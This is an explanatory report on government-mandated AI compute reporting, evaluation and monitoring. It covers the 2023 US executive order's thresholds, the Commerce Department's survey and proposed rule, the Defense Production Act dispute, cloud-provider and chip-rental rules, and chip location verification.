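# Government-required evaluation, monitoring and compute reporting for AI developers

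## What the mandates require and whom they bind

Several governments now require companies that build or use artificial intelligence to report on their systems, submit them to tests, or notify an authority when something goes wrong. The United States started with an executive order in October 2023, the European Union's AI Act began taking effect in August 2024, and China and a handful of US states also have rules. The duties vary a good deal, but in each case the government decides at least part of what the company must hand over, in what form, or who does the checking.

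### What governments cannot see

Developers know what data went into a model, which safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests, but much of this information stays inside the company, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers. The report acknowledges that companies have legitimate reasons not to disclose training data, including intellectual property and model security. Before the first reporting rules, governments learned of a new model when the company announced it, or earlier if the company chose to tell them, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

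The gap is widest for models that a company uses only in-house. A regulator normally decides whether an activity falls under the law, then compels disclosure, checks compliance and enforces. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) places the problem at the first step, because a regulator has no independent way to find out that an internal system exists. Michael Sellitto, a policy head at Anthropic, said in December 2026 that internal models are sometimes weeks or a couple of months ahead of what the public knows, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026).

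A company could narrow the gap by publishing more, but it would put itself at a disadvantage if its competitors did not do the same. When OpenAI released figures in November 2026 on how well its models predict text, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic responded within weeks with its own curve, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. Rivals do sometimes disclose such data voluntarily, but both companies chose what to publish and when, and nothing obliges either to publish more. Companies are even less likely to volunteer bad news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, predicts that developers will not share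 near-misses that could hurt their reputation, however much they are encouraged to, and concludes that governments will have to mandate some disclosure.

The main argument against mandates is that good practice spreads without them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take an interest in the practice. Yet the same essay calls the commercial race to the bottom very real and asks for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives his reason, which is that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Amodei has an interest here, since a law would make Anthropic's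 rivals take precautions that Anthropic already takes. But the case for legislation doesn't depend on his word, because a government can't plan around a promise that any one company can drop.

### Three kinds of system

Governments require compute reporting to learn what companies are building, evaluation to learn what a model can do, and monitoring to learn what has gone wrong. One statute may contain all three, as the EU's AI Act does, but each has a different limitation. Even an accurate compute report may not show whether a model is dangerous, a test covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test for, and an incident report usually arrives after the harm.

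A reporting system is *shared* when a government sets up or specifies one form, registry, test procedure or testing body that every covered company must use. Much of what AI laws require does not meet this definition. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine state, European and industry schemes in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that all nine call for a safety framework, a published document in which a company explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. Each company writes its own, so a government that reads five of them gets five descriptions that use different terms. This is one reason common forms and tests are worth the trouble they cause.

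A system of reporting, testing or auditing is *mandatory* when the law makes it compulsory because of a particular fact or event, called a trigger. A trigger can be passing a certain amount of computation, a public release or a crash. The US government tests some models before release under agreements that have no trigger, because the companies signed them voluntarily.

The developers are *independent* only in that they are not part of the state, so the term covers both Google and a six-person university group. Some rules also apply to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system whether or not they built it, such as an employer that screens applicants with software it bought.

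Legislators choose how far along this chain a law reaches. CSIS reports that California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, bind only developers, whereas California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have put duties on compute providers and auditors. The US state laws target very large developers and catastrophes, which they define by a threshold of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. European law covers more models and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and rights violations, and it lets the authorities designate smaller models that they consider a systemic risk.

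### Counting training compute

Most of these laws identify large models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the measure of speed that chip makers quote. CSIS, for example, mistakenly describes the legal thresholds as operations per second.

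A standard approximation gives the total from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often a short word or part of one, on which it trains. The 6 comes from the work that each parameter does for each token. Producing a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about twice as much, so four more operations. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and then only that fraction counts.)

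Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU's compute threshold of 10^25, above which extra duties apply, and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order. The model's developer must therefore notify the European Commission, but would not have had to notify the US government under the order. A model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would cross the EU threshold at about 110 billion parameters and the US threshold at about 1.1 trillion.

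One can also calculate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, the example model would need about 190,000 chip-weeks, and more in practice because chips seldom run at full speed. A cloud company can estimate a customer's compute this way without seeing the model.

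Which compute belongs in the total is less settled. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text (pre-training) and then refine it with further training. A recital of the EU's AI Act counts all compute meant to enhance the model before deployment. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent and in the largest ordinary case about 14 per cent. The difference hardly matters for the example model, but an extra 14 per cent would carry a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training over the American threshold. Their argument dates from 2024, before developers put so much effort into the later stages of training, and it holds up less well now than the rest of the paper.

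### Why lawmakers chose compute, and what it misses

A legal duty based on compute can begin before a model exists, because developers know in advance how much compute they will use. A large training run ties up tens of thousands of chips, and no company starts one without calculating the cost. A rule based on dangerous abilities would target the risk more directly, but Belfield explains that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, and by then someone may have misused or stolen it.

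Heim and Koessler give other reasons for using training compute. It is easy to calculate, and outsiders can check the figure against chip use without learning trade secrets. It is also hard to game, because using less compute generally produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can tune a model to do worse on a particular benchmark. Compute also tracks spending. At 2024 rental prices, they estimate that the computing for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Those costs kept most universities and start-ups out of scope. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) takes a similar view, that lawmakers use compute mainly because it identifies systems of concern early and easily, though imperfectly.

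Compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting text), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. These relationships are loose, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve only as a first filter. Crossing a compute threshold should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards a company must adopt.

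By late 2026, the link between pre-training loss and capability looked very loose. Kaplan compared pre-training loss with scores on a general capability index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the numbers for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards. This can raise capability without changing pre-training loss.

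Compute was no better a guide. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that relays a clarification from the company. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the lesson for lawmakers is that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone can miss capable models. He added that reliance on this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold. Even so, the disclosure is strong evidence against using 10^26 FLOP as the only test, and Anthropic had little to gain by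 making it.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed 10^25 instead, which creates the opposite problem. The investor David Sacks objected in a post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that such a line would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Forecasts partly support him. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, warns that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the line. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper chips are a reason to raise it. No single number can account for both, so a fixed threshold probably needs a second criterion, such as test results or the number of users.

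### How companies can respond

A company subject to such a rule can comply fully, comply minimally, file late or empty reports, or refuse. Full compliance means giving the authority, on time, the information that the rule exists to obtain. Minimal compliance satisfies only the wording. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which proposes a list of facts for companies to report, concedes that developers could treat any such standard as a ceiling. Late or empty reports are hard to police because an authority with no other source of information can't easily distinguish a company that is hiding an incident from one that has had none.

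Lobbying targets the text of a law before it passes. New York's RAISE Act at first required outside evaluation of models, but CSIS reports that the requirement met fierce opposition, and the signed version omits it. California's legislature added a similar duty to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill was final. Once a law has passed, a company can ask a court to suspend it or strike it down. The federal government could also sue, and an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws.

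A company can also pull a product from the place where the rule applies, or never launch it there. It can avoid the rule at less cost by staying just under a threshold, provided the model is still good enough to sell.

Support is the hardest response to interpret, because companies sometimes back or write rules that may suit them. In October 2026 the press obtained a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who described the draft as a translation of existing proposals for a few congressional offices that had asked what the proposals would look like as law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to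 stop, and that Anthropic promised changes. Sacks attacked the same draft for going too far. McCandlish expects a 10^25 threshold to burden Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its peers.

A company's motives for supporting a rule are hard to establish from outside, but it is easier to ask whether the rule would make the company do anything new. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice, so a company gives up little by endorsing them. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. It set Anthropic at odds with other big firms, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic had by then committed to letting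 outside evaluators work inside the company, so the requirement would probably be less of a burden for it than for a rival starting from nothing.

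## The United States requirement to report training compute, 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building the largest AI models and from anyone who owned a computing cluster big enough to train one. The requirement lasted less than 15 months. In that time, the department is known to have carried out one survey and proposed one rule, which it never finalized.

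### What the order required

The order covered developers of "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that do well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Helping a non-expert make a biological weapon is one such task. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards against misuse.

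The order also set provisional reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA (Federal Register, 2023). The Commerce Department could change both thresholds.

A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It had to report who owned and who held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model) and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government issued its planned guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether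 a model could copy itself. A company that had run no such tests did not have to report any results.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct parts of the economy for national defence and collect information for that purpose. Congress had passed no law that required the reporting.

### The threshold for computing clusters

Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. A cluster qualified if it was in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Network speed matters because chips that train one model together must keep exchanging results, and on slow links they spend much of their time waiting. A data centre full of web servers may therefore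 be of little use for training, even if it has many chips.

Dividing the model threshold by this speed gives the time such a cluster needs to train a reportable model:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 12 days

Real clusters fall well short of their theoretical maximum. At 40 per cent utilisation, a plausible figure for a large training run, the job takes more than twice as long:

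10^6 seconds ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

The cluster threshold therefore covered anyone who could train a reportable model in about a month. In 2023, reaching it would have taken about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running at full speed, or a little over 100,000 of the newer H100s, which are about three times as good according to an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The same article cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s, which would have reached about 8 per cent of the threshold.

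A smaller cluster could still train a reportable model by running for longer. A cluster with a quarter of the threshold speed, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would take nearly four months. The developer would have to report the model even though the cluster's owner would not have to report the cluster.

### The first reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports and surveys defence industries, was responsible for collecting the reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 29 January, the White House announced the start of reporting. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start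 safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

The companies reported through the same survey but did not use a common set of tests. Boak reported that they had committed to a set of categories for safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. BIS could compare what two companies had tested for, but not easily how well their models had done.

Little is publicly known about which companies complied. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to name the companies covered by the requirement, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini told its clients that the department had received initial responses from major AI developers and compute providers by September 2024. No company is publicly known to have refused. Because BIS keeps the answers confidential, outsiders can't tell whether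 anyone replied late or left questions blank.

Some of the questions can be inferred from the complaints about them. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) asked BIS to focus less on a "pause" in development or deployment and more on whether a company had the right safeguards. It also wanted the questions to reflect what outside evaluators do, which seldom includes deciding whether a model is fit for release. The survey collected benchmark scores as well, and SIIA warned that developers could game some of them.

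SIIA mentioned that, after the survey went out, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed on principles for counting training compute. Companies answering in January 2024 had no such principles. If they counted differently, a model near the 10^26-operation threshold might have been above it by one company's count and below it by another's.

It is unclear what the government learned from the survey. BIS did not publish the results, and the rule it proposed in September contains little information that BIS could only have got from the survey. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model or cluster thresholds, which is a wide range given that it had just surveyed the industry. It cited public research by Epoch AI for its statement that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The confidentiality rules may have kept BIS from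 using what it knew, in which case officials learned more from the survey than the proposal suggests.

### The proposed rule

The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", so one survey could not satisfy it. BIS released a proposal for regular reporting on 9 September 2024, when AI legislation had stalled in Congress (Shepardson, *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers*). The full text appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later.

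The proposal covered American companies and their foreign branches, American citizens and permanent residents, and anyone else located in the United States. Universities and research centres counted as companies. Anyone covered would have to email BIS if they planned, within the next six months, to carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a large cluster. The emails would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October.

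BIS would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to complete them, and seven days to answer any request for clarification. The questions would cover the subjects listed in the order, but BIS could ask about others. A company that reported a single training run and had no further plans would still have to confirm by email that it had none, every quarter for seven more quarters.

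BIS also raised the network speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would leave out some slower ones. It dropped the words about a single data centre, so an owner could no longer avoid reporting by spreading a cluster over several buildings. It specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and it excluded sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros that lets chip makers advertise higher speeds. Biological models would get a separate survey.

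Another change was probably a mistake. The order counted all the compute used to train a *model*, but the proposed rule counted the compute used in a *training run*, which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.3 × 10^26 exceeds the order's threshold. Under the proposed rule, the developer could argue that these were two runs, each too small to report. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) complained that the definition was unclear, though it wanted BIS to respond by listing activities that companies need not report.

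The quarterly schedule also meant that a company could finish training a model before BIS heard of it. A company that decided on a training run on 16 April would not have to report it until 15 July, and on a cluster at the threshold the run would take about 29 days. Developers usually plan large runs further ahead than that, but the rule did not oblige them to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risk, suggested in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) that BIS match the schedule to the typical length of large training runs and require extra reports of significant unexpected developments.

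### How companies and their critics responded

The companies' main complaint was about the workload. BIS had estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, which is 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or about 83 hours per quarterly report. CCIA wrote that this "vastly underestimates" the work, and SIIA agreed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that a report would need input from lawyers and from the people who run the computers, build the models, test them and forecast customer demand. The Chamber asked for annual reports, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted two a year. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions.

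The 333 hours that the Chamber called the maximum per company is the minimum, because dividing the same total among fewer companies gives each of them more. Even so, the burden looks small beside the cost of the activity that triggers it. None of these associations offered its own estimate, but if the true figure were ten times higher and each hour cost $200, a company would spend about $670,000 a year. That is 1 per cent of the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for the computing in a single run of 10^26 operations. Annual reports would also have widened the gap in the schedule, because BIS might not have learned of an unplanned run until about ten months after it ended.

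The objection about trade secrets was stronger. The reports would describe how a company guarded its weights and where its clusters were, information that a thief or a foreign intelligence service would want. BIS proposed to collect the notifications by email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email gives little protection if someone breaks into the inbox. It recommended a system closer to the secure web portals that another federal agency already used. The Defense Production Act already barred the government from publishing what companies reported unless the president found that secrecy harmed national defence, but the associations also wanted an explicit exemption from freedom of information requests. BIS could have granted both requests and still collected the same information.

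Reporting would take staff time, but neither section 4.2 nor the proposed rule gave the government power to approve a model or delay its release, and a company could keep training while it answered questions. Industry groups also told the press in January 2024 that government review would slow innovation, Axios reported, but this objection misunderstood what the rule did.

The leading developers asked for less than their trade associations did. Bullock (2024) summarised their comments in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. Anthropic wanted two reports a year, more time to answer, some changed definitions and secure handling of the data. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to limit how it used that information. Neither company opposed compulsory reporting itself, which did not surprise Bullock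 because both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. Under the rule, however, BIS would have chosen the questions, and a company that failed to answer could have faced civil or criminal penalties.

Other commenters thought BIS should also collect information from people outside the companies' official reporting. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a voluntary channel for individual staff and third parties, because a rule that relies on a company's own account can miss whatever the company leaves out. The Future of Life Institute's comment (Chaudhry, 2024) made a similar proposal and added a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware. Either measure would have given BIS information to check the companies' answers against, which the proposed rule did not provide.

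### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Critics of the order argued that the president had no authority to create the reporting duty. BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony as "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. Presidents had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries. BIS had made such a study of artificial intelligence in 1994, but a duty to report every quarter with no end date was new.

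The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued in its comment that the Act is an emergency statute and does not cover peacetime purposes unrelated to defence production. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, found that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises, and concluded from this history that Biden lacked the authority for parts of his order.

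BIS began by arguing that manufacturers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. To ensure that such models were available, it said, the government had to know who was building them. Before relying on the models, the government had to know whether they behaved predictably and could withstand a cyberattack. It also had to know what dangerous abilities developers had found, because an enemy or a terrorist group might use similar models. By this reasoning, the results of red-team tests on biological weapons also count as information about the defence industry.

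Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the government would win in court. Section 705 sets no time limit on surveys, and the Act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. He also pointed out that presidents of both parties had used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis.

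Bullock has the better argument about the wording of section 705. The government's weak point was its stated purpose, because Buchanan had told the press that the reports were meant to ensure models were safe for the public, whereas the proposed rule justified them by the needs of the defence industry. A court might have accepted both purposes, but a challenger would have quoted Buchanan. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but also urged Congress to authorise it explicitly, which would have settled the legal question.

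No court ruled on the question. Bullock noted that a lawsuit would probably have had to come from a company subject to the rule, and that none of the leading developers seemed inclined to bring one. He expected the reporting requirements to survive unless the next administration changed policy.

### Revocation and the fate of the proposed rule

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked many of Biden's orders, including 14110, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Some papers attribute the revocation to Order 14179, Trump's own order on AI, but he signed that one three days later.

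The proposed rule never took effect, so no company has had to send BIS a quarterly report on its training compute. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS issued no final version in the three months before the executive order behind the rule was revoked. BIS does not seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal, but without that order it is dead in practice. The legal database AGORA lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed and not enacted, although its copy of the text dates from November 2024 and may be out of date. Revoking the order did not repeal the Defense Production Act, since a president can't repeal a statute by executive order.

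The requirement was easy to end because it depended on an order that a new president could revoke with a signature. A final rule would have taken longer to undo, since an agency normally has to propose repealing a regulation and invite comments. Repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress. The companies had asked for fewer reports and better security, but their objections played little visible part in the end of the requirement, which resulted from the election.

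### Whether the threshold would still catch frontier models

If the order had stayed in force with its threshold of 10^26 operations, it would not have applied to most of the Claude models of 2026, and so would have missed many of the models it was meant to identify. Kaplan put most of those Claude models below the threshold, and a post by backslashN quotes Anthropic's statement that "in many cases they used considerably less". One reply to the post guesses that the models above the threshold include Mythos and Fable, the company's largest, and that several versions of its Opus model fall below it.

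Omaar (2024) of the Center for Data Innovation warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that compute thresholds might miss high-performing models. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released within a year of that warning, in the summer of 2025, took less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern of growth. Transformer attributes the change to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. A threshold can therefore miss high-performing models even when developers aren't trying to evade it, since neither cause is related to regulation.

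BIS could have lowered the threshold, because the order told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly. But in 2024 the agency seems to have expected to raise it. In its proposal, the agency predicted that more companies would cross the threshold as the technology advanced, and that updates might then limit how many had to report. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point for regulation when it supported California's S.B. 53, according to IT之家, but later began to recommend a lower threshold.

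The cluster threshold would probably have stayed useful for longer. Developers need chips to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train new models, so they keep buying hardware even when individual training runs stop growing. Epoch AI's analyst estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, several times the number of H100s needed to meet the threshold, though they may not all have been in one network. BIS would have learned from a cluster report that a company could train a very large model, but not that it had trained a smaller one that was just as capable.

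## Reporting by cloud companies and by the chips themselves

Governments usually cannot check a developer's report of how much compute it used to train a model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that rules in the United States and the European Union rely on figures that developers calculate themselves, and that neither government has an independent technical way to verify them. Governments could also get information from cloud companies, which measure customers' computing use to bill them, and from chips, which can respond to a signal from a distant server.

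The United States has worked on both cloud and chip reporting, mainly to keep track of foreign users. The cloud proposal covered only foreign customers, and the chip bill covers only exported chips, so neither would provide a check on the figures of an American developer training models in the United States. Belfield says the cloud reports are meant to prevent an undetected training run.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

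BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed a rule for US companies that rent customers processors and storage to run their own software. The rule drew on two executive orders. President Trump's Order 13984, from January 2021, called for identity checks because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. Order 14110 added reports on AI training.

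Each cloud company would have had to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of them or had substantial control over them. The company could have chosen its own method of verification. It would have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed or fell out of use, and tell the Commerce Department every year how often verification had failed. Foreign resellers of its services would have had to run the same checks, but BIS decided that the rule should not cover foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies.

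The proposal would have given a cloud company 15 days to report a transaction that "results or could result" in a foreign customer training a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. It set no compute threshold because BIS left the technical definition of such a model to a later notice. The duty would have applied if the company knew of the transaction or had reason to know, so it could not avoid reporting by choosing not to look. In one of BIS's examples, a US company invests in a foreign start-up and pays partly in cloud credits. The company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the start-up will use the credits to train such a model.

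The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected its model weights and list any serious security breaches in the past four years.

A company that broke the rule faced a maximum civil penalty of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so the maximum penalty for one would be around $140 million. Wilful violations could bring a $1 million fine or, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department could also restrict or ban accounts for a foreign customer or a whole country that used American servers for cyberattacks.

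### What a cloud company can see

Billing records show which chips a customer rented, how many, and for how long. Ansari adds that cloud companies also record how the chips are connected, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. This is enough to calculate the most compute that a customer can have used. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days (7.8 × 10^6 seconds):

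20,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

That figure is the most the chips could have performed. At 40 per cent utilisation the customer would have performed only about 6 × 10^25 operations, so the bill alone can't show whether a training run passed 10^26. It also doesn't show whether all the work went into one model, since the customer may have trained several or used some of the chips to serve its own users.

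Software can help separate AI training from other computing work. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals such as power draw and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on uncooperative customers, and customers can get around compute thresholds even if the classifiers work.

The cloud company knows much less about the model itself. SIIA (2024), whose members include cloud companies, told BIS that these companies normally see only how much capacity a customer uses and on what kind of infrastructure. They don't know how the customer trains its models or protects them, and a customer who regards this as a trade secret is unlikely to tell them. SIIA was right, since billing systems don't record a customer's security breaches. BIS could have asked for only the chips, hours and dates and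 still learned of most large training runs.

### Objections on cost and privacy

SIIA estimated that the identity checks would cost $2.5 billion a year. It multiplied the US cloud infrastructure industry's revenue of $48.6 billion by the share of revenue that American banks spent on checking their customers in 2019, about 5.2 per cent. The estimate is probably too high, because the proposal required verification only of foreign customers and let each company design its own checks. BIS also believed that many cloud companies already collected the basic information. SIIA's point that small companies would find the work hardest is more convincing, since few of them have a compliance department.

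The privacy objection was partly legal. The Stored Communications Act, a US statute, bars cloud companies from disclosing customer records to the government without legal process unless an exception applies. SIIA argued that no exception covered the training reports, and that an agency can't override a statute with a rule. It also warned that foreign customers would move to cloud companies outside the United States, and that the reports could endanger a US-EU agreement on personal data transfers.

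BIS had answered some of these worries in the proposal. It argued that privacy laws either did not protect the information or allowed exceptions for it, and it had dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers. Cloud companies with good programmes against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, though not from the training reports. When it announced the proposal, BIS pointed out that other industries already had to identify their customers. SIIA replied that banks, the obvious example, make their checks within a body of national and international law on suspicious payments, and that cloud computing has no equivalent.

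### The legal position in December 2026

The 2024 proposal is not in force. FR Tracker's automated index page, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), shows no final rule paired with it, and the training reports lost their legal basis when Trump revoked Order 14110. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, so BIS could in principle still finalise the identity checks. Compute providers answered the government's 2024 survey about their own clusters, but the rule that would have made them report on customers never took effect. Ansari therefore goes too far in arguing that Order 14110 showed reporting by cloud companies to be feasible in practice.

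A different rule requires companies to check who is renting advanced chips. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule should stop foreign companies from getting round chip export limits by renting computing power in third countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

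At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model quickly. The cluster threshold in Order 14110 was much higher, at over 100,000 H100s.

Under the rule, companies mostly keep records rather than report to the government. BIS expects suppliers to hold evidence that a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

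The rule may be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS used to advise companies that export rules did not cover renting out computing power. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it believed it needed new legislation to regulate it.

### How response time limits a chip's distance

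To verify a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so:

maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × response time ÷ 2

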